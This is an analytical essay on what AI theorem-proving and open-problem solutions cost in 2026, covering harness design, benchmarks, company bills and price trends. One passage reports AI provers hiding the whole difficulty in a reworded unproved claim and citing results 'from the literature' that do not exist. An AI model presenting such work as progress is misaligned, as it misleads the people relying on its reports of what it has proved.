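The same model can give very different results for the same money in two different harnesses, in large part because of token prices. A model has to reread its context at every step. If the provider has cached that context, rereading it typically costs a tenth as much as fresh input and a hundredth as much as newly written text. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback and gets at most 0.5% of its input from the cache, compared with 74% to 94% for h1. With Gemini 3 Flash and a $20 cap, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems and h1 solved 69. On one 1972 problem, h1 found a proof for $0.15, while AxProverBase spent $20.01 on 287 versions without finding one. Of those versions, 175 failed because they tried to load a library file that Lean could not find.

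Moalla and colleagues varied the number of turns h1 worked between note-taking breaks. It solved 50 of the 100 problems with a break after every turn, 72 with a break every ten turns and 60 with one every 200. Long contexts were cheap to reread, but the model worked less well in them.

Tools matter about as much. Without library search and a scratchpad for testing fragments of Lean, h1 solved 49 problems instead of 69. Adding back almost any one of the tools recovered most of the loss, so having some way to look things up and check them seems to matter more than which tool provides it.

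Results also depend on whether a system keeps working after a failure. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, solved 63 of 100 graduate-level algebra problems with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 73 when given h1's prompt and Lean tools, and h1 solved 83 with the same model. Part of the difference is that Claude Code can stop or stall after a rejected proof. On one problem it submitted the same file 170 times, whereas h1 changed its file after each of 17 setbacks and succeeded. h1's instructions also tell the model never to give up on a problem because it is open. On the six Erdős problems, one attempt with these detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

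Another way to save money is to organise the proof before searching for it. In *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a model draws up a blueprint, a network of definitions and smaller claims that together imply the theorem. Separate provers then work on the claims in parallel. When they fail to prove a claim, the system splits it into easier ones or, if a prover has shown that it is false, repairs it. On 292 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, at least one claim in the blueprint turned out to be false, and a single linear attempt could easily have wasted its budget on such a claim.

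Goedel-Architect solved 75.6% of PutnamBench for $294 in total, or $0.44 a problem. Chung and colleagues estimate that Hilbert, an earlier system that anyone can run, would cost about $244 a problem. Much of this gap comes from Goedel-Architect's cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a fairer comparison on 200 problems with the same model, Goedel-Architect's blueprint system solved 76.0%, and a simple agent with tools solved 54.5% in 32 attempts. But h1, a better simple agent using the same model, later reached 75.6% for $0.46 a problem and 89.0% for $1.08. So most of the saving from organisation disappeared once the simple agent improved. Organisation can still help on a hard problem. A system called MerLean proved BurnsidePrimeDegree with Opus 4.7 by breaking it into 32 parts, although the same model had failed eleven times in h1.

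Extra rounds of revision in Goedel-Architect bring diminishing returns, as usual. The system solved 200 problems with its first blueprint and 508 after 16 rounds of revision, and each doubling of the rounds added roughly the same number. It spent an average of $0.21 on each problem it solved and $1.14 on each one it didn't, so nearly two-thirds of the money went on the quarter of the problems it never solved.

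In one experiment, a good idea helped where repeated attempts had failed. Chung and colleagues picked nine problems that the system had failed to solve and ran it 4 to 12 times on each without success. They then started the blueprint from an ordinary written proof by a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the system solved all nine in a similar number of runs. They cannot rule out that far more computing would have worked without the hint.

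### From solved problems to open ones

Success rates on open problems are much lower. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős problems then stated in Lean in the public collection Formal Conjectures, and it solved nine. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Another, open since 1996, concerns the whole numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and those that do so in base 4. The system proved that, over some long ranges, the sums of a number from each set make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on number patterns. Gemini had translated those conjectures into Lean, and as a safeguard the system first had to prove that each translation gave the right opening terms of the sequence.

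The full system combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with AlphaProof, a specialised prover, and a pool of partial proofs that a cheaper model ranks by promise. A basic version, which runs separate copies of Gemini and checks their proofs in Lean, later solved all nine Erdős problems too. On two of the six problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues plotted, the full system cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic version. On the other four it cost about twice as much. Grouping the basic version's attempts in ones, threes, sixes and tens gave diminishing returns, as expected. The basic version solved none of the nine problems when it used smaller Gemini models, so repeated attempts did not make up for a weaker model.

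Solving an Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in inference, but that excludes attempts on problems the system failed to solve. If each of the 344 failures had cost as much as a success, the cost per solution would be 39 times higher, or nearly $12,000 at $300 a run. The failures may well have cost more than the successes, since the system could run for up to 3,000 sessions before giving up.

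Longer runs probably would not have turned many of the failures into proofs either. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best partial proofs from a sample of the failures and found that the system had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Instructing it not to do this did not help, so more attempts of this kind would mostly produce more rewordings. Other partial proofs relied on results "from the literature" that do not exist.

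The results for h1 are similar. Moalla and colleagues ran it on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, and GPT-5.6 Sol settled eight. Two concern Erdős problems, three concern integer sequences, two are conjectures about graphs, and one proves that a certain highly entangled quantum state exists. The formal statements of the graph conjectures had to be corrected first. Several other apparent successes were short disproofs of badly written statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary condition.

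The same model in the same harness solved 78 of the 100 research conjectures with known answers and only 3.4% of the open ones. Some of that gap may exist because the training data included published proofs of the settled conjectures, an effect Moalla and colleagues say they cannot measure. Selection probably matters more, because the open problems are those left after mathematicians, and by now several AI systems, had solved the easier ones.

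Fixed benchmarks can therefore show how the cost of a solve rises as the budget grows, and which harness wastes less. Near the top of the scale, though, the curve has to flatten because the problems run out. PutnamBench has 672 problems, so GPT-5.5 could not have solved more than that on any budget, and this limit doesn't measure how much other mathematics it could do.

Benchmarks made of open problems avoid this ceiling for now. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 conjectures in Lean for a system to prove or disprove, 50 of them from Formal Conjectures. But ordinary mathematical questions can be hard to fit into this format. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has to split the question into three conjectures.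 It also gives no credit for proposing a fruitful new question or building the theory needed to attack an old one.

The cost curves also come from systems of modest scale. h1 is one agent editing a single file, with tools for Lean but none for numerical experiments or web search. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run exchanged millions of messages, and Moalla and colleagues leave open how well a simple loop would perform at that scale.

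## What have AI solutions to open problems cost so far?

AI companies have published usable cost figures for only four efforts on famous open problems, all in 2026. One figure is in dollars, two are in tokens and one is in hours, and each covers a different part of the work. Benchmark cost curves are tidier because the researchers who run benchmarks record every failure, whereas the companies decide what to publish about their work on open problems.

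### Two small bills in August

At the start of August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. One solution settled a central question in group theory by showing that non-sofic groups exist. Another tightened the limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates", the prices developers pay for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, found the solutions, so the estimate uses another model's prices. It also covers only the search for the arguments. Staff then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each proof into Lean. OpenAI gives no cost for either step.

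OpenAI's wording suggests that figure is a total for all ten problems, or about $200 each. The blogger Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a post with the same title as OpenAI's, took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem. Even $2,000 is cheap for a problem that specialists had left open for ten years.

Models that people could already use were able to solve some of the ten problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi recounts that Levent Alpöge gave the same problems to Anthropic's Fable model with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of one of the ten results in 2016, had tried an older model, GPT-5.5, on the full version a month earlier and made little progress.

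Anthropic published its figure on 10 August. The zeta function equals zero at certain points, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all of those that matter for the primes lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised that bound to 67.2% (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026).

Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over the next day and a half it coordinated about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each take on part of a job. Two developed the key ideas, and 13 others supplied them with ideas. Another 30 looked for new ideas and found none, 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. The work took two sessions and 31 million output tokens, which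 are the tokens a model writes rather than reads.

That bill includes the cost of the half of the subagents that came up with nothing new. It seems to leave out the Lean version, which Claude produced with another member of staff, and it certainly leaves out the time of the two Anthropic mathematicians and two outside experts who examined the proof.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The September work cost thousands of times more. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set a new model, in training since 28 August, to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other important problems.

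OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a run in which researchers gave groups of agents different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no internal friction. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and replaced the model with a further trained version when one became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

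The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had roughly 10,000 agents running at once. It found its solution about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents, out of 300 billion tokens and 4.9 million messages across all the problems tried. More than half of the tokens were used on other problems, and no other Millennium problem was solved.

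The $15 million often quoted for Navier–Stokes comes from *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), which priced all 300 billion tokens at GPT-6 Astra's public rate of $50 per million output tokens. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes itself would cost $6.5 million. Both figures are illustrative, because the model that did the work was stronger than Astra and nobody outside OpenAI knows what it costs to run. They also leave out input tokens, which can make up a large part of an agent's bill. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports only that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing.

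OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. It spent more than six times that amount on the solution, at public prices, so the prize is a poor guide to the most anyone will pay for a theorem.

### Hundreds of results at three hours each

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. It sorted them into 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription product.

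OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Exceptions included a result on where the zeros of the zeta function can lie and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) quotes lines from the prompt telling the model that it was meant to solve the problem even if the problem was open, and concludes that OpenAI "was trying a lot less than maximally hard."

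The three-hour figure is an average over results, so it excludes problems on which the model made no progress. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, the evaluation took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 families. The true figure may be higher if failed runs lasted longer than successful ones.

The time per family may also have varied widely. If 370 families took one hour each and the other two took 373 hours each, the average would still be three hours. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not publish the computing used on each problem, so outsiders cannot tell whether the famous results were among the expensive ones. The article also quotes Andrew Sutherland, who thinks that until others can run the model, people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified.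 His doubt about how the proofs were produced also applies to their cost.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of 9.3%, or about one success for every 11 problems. The rate is rough because some families report partial progress, such as a better bound, and a family need not match one problem on the list. The number of papers has also changed. *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 more within a day, and Understanding AI counted 706 results in November.

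### A proof with no published bill

The computing cost of the Riemann hypothesis result, the most famous of the year, does not seem to be public. Alpöge worked intensively with Claude for about six weeks, but the numbers of agents and tokens used are not known.

The length of the proof is a poor measure of the work behind it, because the proof lost more than 99% of its length in five days. The original 17 million lines of Lean took hours to compile (Singal 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*). Alpöge said that the code was "full of garbage obviously", and Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that it soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician who checked the 76,000-line version by computer, dates it to 25 November, five days after the original. The 17 million lines may mostly reflect how Claude writes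 Lean when nobody asks it to be brief.

### The bills side by side

The last column of the table prices every effort with a published token count at $50 per million output tokens, to put them on one scale. These figures are not estimates of what either company paid.

| Effort (2026) | Published figure | What the figure covers | At $50 per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, August | About $2,000 at Sol prices | Finding the ten arguments | No token count |
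| Zeros of the zeta function, August | 31 million output tokens | Two sessions, with their dead ends | $1,550 |
| Navier–Stokes, September | 130 billion output tokens | Agents' work on this problem | $6.5 million |
| All problems tried in the Navier–Stokes effort | 300 billion output tokens | That work plus the other problems | $15 million |
| 372 result families, October | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Average over successes | No token count |
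| Riemann hypothesis, November | None | – | – |

The Navier–Stokes work used about 4,200 times as many output tokens as the zeta result. Most of the gap comes from using about 170 times as many agents. Each agent also wrote about 25 times as much, 13 million tokens compared with half a million. These are rough averages because the number of agents changed during the run.

In this table, the cost of a result rises by a factor of thousands between August and September and collapses in October. These changes are very weak evidence of a trend, because the companies chose both the problems and the budgets. OpenAI put 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes because it wanted an answer in days. Nobody has repeated the run with 1,000 agents, so we know that 130 billion tokens were enough, but not whether fewer would have been.

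### What the bills leave out

Leaving out failed attempts distorts these figures most. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, and that it had not spent much on any of them. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. At those rates, OpenAI would have needed to try between 200 and 1,000 problems to get ten solutions. If each failure also cost $200, the cost per solution rises from $200 to between $4,000 and $20,000.

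Companies seldom publish what their failed attempts cost. Defector gives a figure for one in physics, in which an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. That is about 13 times as many tokens as the zeta result's output, though the 400 million may include input.

A list of problems fixed in advance removes most of this bias. When Understanding AI checked in August, AI systems had solved three of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's set of open problems, mostly the less interesting ones. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) went through five older lists, including the Millennium problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, and by mid-August found three items solved with AI that year. Neither count includes costs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* is more useful for estimating costs because every system gets the same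 $300 for each problem by default, so the total includes money spent on failures. That test is biased in the other direction, because it also requires a Lean proof, and Epoch AI describes writing one as essentially a separate project on top of the mathematics.

No row of the table includes training costs. Leaving them out is reasonable when an existing model can solve the problem, because a company trains a model once and also uses it for work like writing software and answering email, so any share assigned to mathematics would be arbitrary. But when a problem needs a better model, the further training is part of the cost of solving it. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes a model that solved two of the ten First Proof problems at the start of a weekend and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as its training continued. Further training was part of the cost of those later solutions.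 The same may be true of Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI switched to a further trained model partway through.

Some costs are also hidden in the choice of problem. The rumour that reached OpenAI concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. By Willison's account, the two had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and Codex heavily. They turned out to have solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of this work before it was public, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers the dispute that followed.

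Even a rumour that someone has succeeded removes much of the doubt about whether more attempts are worth paying for. Willison suggests that such news might now be enough to make a rival spend millions of dollars. Token counts leave out the year that Alpöge and Buckmaster spent, which was part of the work needed to learn that the area was ready.

These costs also exclude human guidance during the runs, which varied widely. Sumner contributed little beyond messages such as "keep going". On Navier–Stokes, the staff decided which problems to drop and which insights to share, and on First Proof they sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy. This guidance probably took few hours and would have cost little compared with $6.5 million. But if a good decision about where to look cuts computing by a factor of ten, the wages of the person who made it don't reflect its value.

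Earlier mathematics is the largest free input to these solutions. Claude's zeta result combines a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The proof of Yuen's problem starts where the 2016 paper left off.

The statistician Nate Silver asked what the same money would have bought if spent on human mathematicians. thezvi guesses not very much in the short term, because good mathematicians are few, already work hard on proofs and take years to train. If that is right, a comparison in dollars overstates what human mathematicians could have done, since nobody could have hired a thousand more of them for a week in September.

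### The race for higher ranks

Unlike most lists of solved problems, a series of records has a natural order of difficulty, because each new record goes further than the last. In 2026, AI systems joined a long-running effort to extend one such series.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions in fractions that generate all the others. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) gives the history of the highest known rank. It was at least 24 in 2000 and at least 28 in 2006, when Noam Elkies found a new curve. Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun raised it to 29 in August 2024, 18 years later (Quanta Magazine, *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record*, 2024). Then Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell, working with an internal version of Claude, recorded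 a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later.

The prompt, printed in Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*, was fairly simple. It consisted of the definition of rank, a request for a curve with 30 independent points, and the format for the answer. A computer can check such an answer easily, so a system can try huge numbers of candidates without a human referee. Bischoff (2026), in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, compares the days Claude took with the years mathematicians had spent.

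By November AI-assisted searches had raised the record to at least 32. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) still treats the race as a sign of weakness in AI. The AI systems extended a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006 and did not find a new one.

Both optimists and sceptics can cite this record. Before 2026 it looked like a case of diminishing returns, with four steps in six years and then one in 18, and extending that trend would have put the next step in the 2040s. Two steps in three days show how badly such an extrapolation can fail when the tools change. But three more steps with an old method could also be a one-time gain from searching faster, after which each new rank becomes expensive again. The computing costs for ranks 30, 31 and 32 would help to decide between these readings, but none seem to be public.

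Mathematicians do not know whether ranks can grow without limit. If they cannot, the record will eventually stop rising for a reason unrelated to the cost of searching.

### Fame, age and length

Labs probably can't reliably estimate the cost of solving a problem from its fame. The most expensive known solution, to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem, took up to 880,000 agent-hours, but the Euler question is also famous and took only about 5,000 (nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours). According to thezvi, the October release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems on a ranking called Proof of Atlas, and most of those results came from the same cheap procedure as the rest. Fame also affects how much a lab is willing to spend, so even a strong correlation between fame and cost would partly reflect that willingness.

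A problem's age predicts its cost no better. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra needed an hour for the 50-year-old Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus spent a few hundred dollars each on solving two Erdős problems that had been open for 56 years. Navier–Stokes had been open for about 90 years. A problem's age includes the years when nobody was working on it. A commentator called neppy, whom thezvi quotes, joked that when AI solves a problem in neppy's field, it has only beaten Dan, the one person who seriously tried it in the past decade.

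Length fails because of the Riemann proof, which is now 224 times shorter than it was on the day of its release.

A problem's distance from existing methods seems to predict its cost better. Several of the cheap results combined known ideas or extended a known argument, and the agents that solved Navier–Stokes started from a new solution to the Euler problem. But this distance is much easier to judge after a problem is solved. Before August, few people would have said that the bound on the zeta zeros would take only two sessions of work, and Anthropic reports that Claude initially rated its chances low.

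If distance does matter, every solved problem should make some others cheaper.

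## Does falling price keep up with harder problems?

Solved problems make the next one cheaper, and so does the very rapid fall in the price of computing. Yet the cost of the hardest tasks keeps rising.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that reaching a given test score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. The paper calculated costs from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens that models used on three tests (PhD-level science questions, contest mathematics and software repairs) by the lowest listed prices. The estimate for record-holders comes from only five to seven models per test.

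The cost of the best score can rise while prices fall because the models that set records are larger and write much more. If prices fall 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the bill for the best score rises 10-fold. The same thing happens in ordinary businesses. IMD (2026), a Swiss business school, reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months after a coding agent spread across 5,000 engineers.

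The 18-fold rise is in dollars, so it already includes the 10-fold fall in prices, and the two don't cancel. If prices drop 10-fold in a year and the record-holder's bill still goes up 5-fold, the work behind the record has grown 50-fold.

### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

The steepest well-documented estimate of the fall in AI prices comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Its researchers tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games over three years, as described in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04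 cents a question, more than 700 times less.

The price of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics, faster than the average, and 7- to 10-fold a year in games, slower than the average. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach a score, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

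Two recent models fit the fast early phase. GPT-6 Astra was setting records in September 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched its overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. At Epoch's early rate, the cost would have fallen to 34% after one quarter.

But an economist's price index shows a much slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 listed prices with model capability scores estimated from public benchmarks to measure how the price of a token changes when capability stays constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. That is a 1.7-fold drop per year, compared with Epoch's 13-fold. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

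Much of the gap arises because Zhu tracks list prices per token across the whole market, whereas Epoch tracks the cheapest way to get an answer, including how many tokens it takes. Even when Zhu looked only at the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, their price per token fell by just 37% to 57% a year. The rest of Epoch's decline would have to come from models needing fewer tokens for the same answer, or from the choice of benchmarks and dates. Zhu also tried to measure prices per completed task, but had token counts from only one moment in 2026 and concludes that these are not enough to test Epoch's finding.

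### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price among algorithms, chips and profit margins. They assume that competition has already removed the profit from the price of models with public weights, because many companies can run them. They therefore attribute the fall in price of these models to technology, and any extra fall for other models to thinner margins. To separate the two parts of technology, they divide out the fall in chip prices, about 30% a year, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year, which this method splits into factors of about 3.2 from algorithms, 1.4 from chips and 1.2 from margins. On contest mathematics, it fell 11.7-fold a year, with almost the same factors from algorithms and chips but 2.5 from margins.

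Thinner margins can lower prices only so far, and their limit is the clearest, since no company can sell below cost indefinitely. Some may already be selling below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in price is a subsidy. Margins can also widen again. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter, summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing is cheap partly because AI cannot yet do much of what the best people do. Once it can, Patel argues, buyers may bid the price up 10-fold or more, at least until robots expand the supply of chips.

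Chips improve slowly by comparison, and smaller transistors no longer account for all of the gain. Some of the rest comes from matching hardware better to the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw arithmetic, because running agents also depends on memory and links between chips.

Algorithmic improvements include distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Distillation has helped to put strong models on home computers, and Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But distillation needs a large model that already has the ability, so it lowers the price of existing abilities and does little for new ones. Another improvement is storing a model's numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts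 memory use by a factor of four, but only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Nobody has shown a limit to how far algorithms as a whole can lower the price.

### Absorbing a 4,200-fold bill

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used about 4,200 times as many output tokens as Claude's August result on the zeta function. If costs fall 13-fold a year, they will fall 4,200-fold in about three and a quarter years. Work that cost $6.5 million at public prices in September 2026 would cost about $1,550 at the end of 2029.

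The answer is quite sensitive to the rate.

| Annual fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years to absorb 4,200-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 19-fold | Roodman and Bye, fastest mathematics benchmark | 2.8 |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, all benchmarks | 3.3 |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, lower end | 5.2 |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms alone | 7.6 |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu, list price per token | 16 |

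The slowdown that Epoch measured lengthens the wait less than one might expect, because prices fall so quickly at first. If the rate of price decline slides steadily from 75-fold a year to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the wait is about 3.6 years.

These waits are short compared with how long the problems have been open. If the price keeps falling 13-fold a year, a lab with a flat budget could take on problems needing about 370,000 times as much work after five years. Under NOVA's cost law with α = 2, 13 times as many attempts yield 3.6 times as many discoveries, so discoveries would keep growing exponentially on constant spending. Spending would rise only if the work needed for the problems people want solved grew more than 13-fold a year.

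### Benchmarks and open problems

All of this assumes that a rate measured on benchmarks carries over to open problems, which is doubtful. The price of a fixed score is the price of repeating what a model has already done, and a second proof of Navier–Stokes for $1,550 would be of little use. The boundary question depends on the cost of solving the next open problem, and a benchmark with a fixed list of questions doesn't include that problem.

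Much of the saving on benchmarks comes from switching to a smaller model that has caught up. That switch may not be possible at the research frontier, where smaller Gemini models solved none of AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős problems. If only the newest and largest model has a realistic chance, a lab has to pay that model's price.

Test questions can also leak into training data, and models can be tuned to the tests. Xataka's article on the Epoch report, *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, mentions Epoch's caveat that companies can tune models to particular tests without an equal gain on real tasks. Of the nine benchmarks Zhu could check, six showed a pattern consistent with test questions getting into training data. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but under one standard way of handling measurement error it cut the estimated annual price fall from 53% to 30%.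 An open problem has no published answer to leak, so the cost of solving one should fall more slowly than the cost of passing a contaminated test.

Mira, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that finished work also needs retries, software to run the model and someone to approve the result. Mira expected the price of these to fall much more slowly. In mathematics, Lean automates only part of the approval.

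Some evidence points the other way. GPT-5.6 Sol proved BurnsidePrimeDegree for a tiny fraction of what an older model's failed attempts had cost, and OpenAI's October results came mostly from single agents. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on mathematics depended less on extra spending than progress on science did. When they held the cost of running each test constant, about half of the improvement over time on GPQA Diamond, a science test, disappeared. Most of the improvement on contest mathematics remained, perhaps because models had gained from training by trial and error, which does not in itself make each answer more expensive.

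A cleaner test would run new systems every few months on the same unsolved problems with the same budget. FrontierMath Erdős, with its default budget of $300 a problem, comes close. The remaining problems are harder on average after each success, so if the number of solutions keeps rising at $300 a problem, prices are falling fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

### Are agents' costs growing faster than their abilities?

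In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord raises the problem for AI agents in general. He starts from METR's graph of the length of task that AI can complete and asks what those tasks cost. Over seven years, the number of parameters in the largest models grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. If tasks get three times longer each year and cost three times as much, an agent's price per hour of human work replaced stays the same. If costs grow faster than task length, agents eventually cost more than people on the longest tasks they can complete, and METR's graph shows abilities that few would pay to use.

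Suppose an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every hour and completes a 10-hour task half the time. It then completes a 100-hour task one time in 1,024. If every attempt runs the full 100 hours, an average success takes 102,400 hours of agent time, compared with 20 hours for the shorter task. The cost of hiring a human rises only 10-fold. In this model, a 13-fold price cut extends the longest affordable task by only about 37 hours, and the next 13-fold cut adds another 37.

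Improving reliability helps much more than lowering the price. If the agent could work for 20 hours instead of 10 before its chance of success fell to half, the length of proof one could afford would double. Splitting the work also keeps the cost from growing exponentially with length, provided that something can check the pieces. Ten 10-hour lemmas, each checked in Lean and kept once proved, would take about 200 hours. Ord's worry should therefore apply less to mathematics than to most fields, except when a proof depends on a single idea that nobody can split up.

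Two replies to Ord use measured costs. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), Epoch AI's reply accepts that harder problems need more thinking but disputes that the cost will stay high, because the same performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. This addresses the worry about the cost of any given task, but not about the cost of work at the frontier, where the problems keep getting harder.

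The safety research group Redwood Research compared the cost of agents' successful runs at the frontier with what a person would charge for the same tasks. The ratio had not risen, and when the analysis counted only successes below a fixed ratio, the length of task that agents could complete still doubled about every three months. I think this is the stronger reply, but Redwood acknowledges that agents may succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for their length, which would make the ratio look better than it is.

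### What steady progress would require

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, asks how fast efficiency has to improve. Lu starts from the scaling law for training, in which a model's prediction error falls towards a floor as computing increases. The error above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−κ), where C is the amount of computing and κ is a small positive number.

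Lu's main proposal is to read C as "logical compute", the amount of arithmetic that a plain, full-precision version of the model would need. The energy required is C divided by an efficiency E, which depends on the chips, the precision of the numbers, the model's design and the software that connects them. Diminishing returns then mean a growing energy bill, and improvements in E keep it affordable. Keeping C and E separate lets engineers see efficiency gains that would be hidden if they counted each saving as a change in C.

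Lu then assumes that efficiency doubles β times a year while the annual energy budget stays constant. With κ = 0.063, the value in Lu's illustration, halving the excess error takes about 60,000 times as much computing. Without any efficiency gains, this would take 60,000 years on a budget that provides one unit of computing a year. It takes about 29 years at β = 0.5, the pace of Moore's Law, and 20 years at β = 0.75, the measured rate for image-recognition algorithms between 2012 and 2019. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold in two years, which corresponds to β = 4.1. At that rate, it would take just over four years.

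Lu warns that the last two rates are not directly comparable, since one measures arithmetic and the other measures price. Price includes margins, and cutting margins does not help train models. The word "requires" in the title is also too strong for the near term. Growing budgets can substitute for efficiency, and Epoch AI puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on computing at 4-fold a year. Efficiency becomes essential once budgets stop growing. Lu's law also covers only the first stage of training, whereas many of the recent gains in mathematics came from later training and longer runs. Lu expects similar laws there but notes that researchers have not agreed on one.

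### Do the results make computing cheaper?

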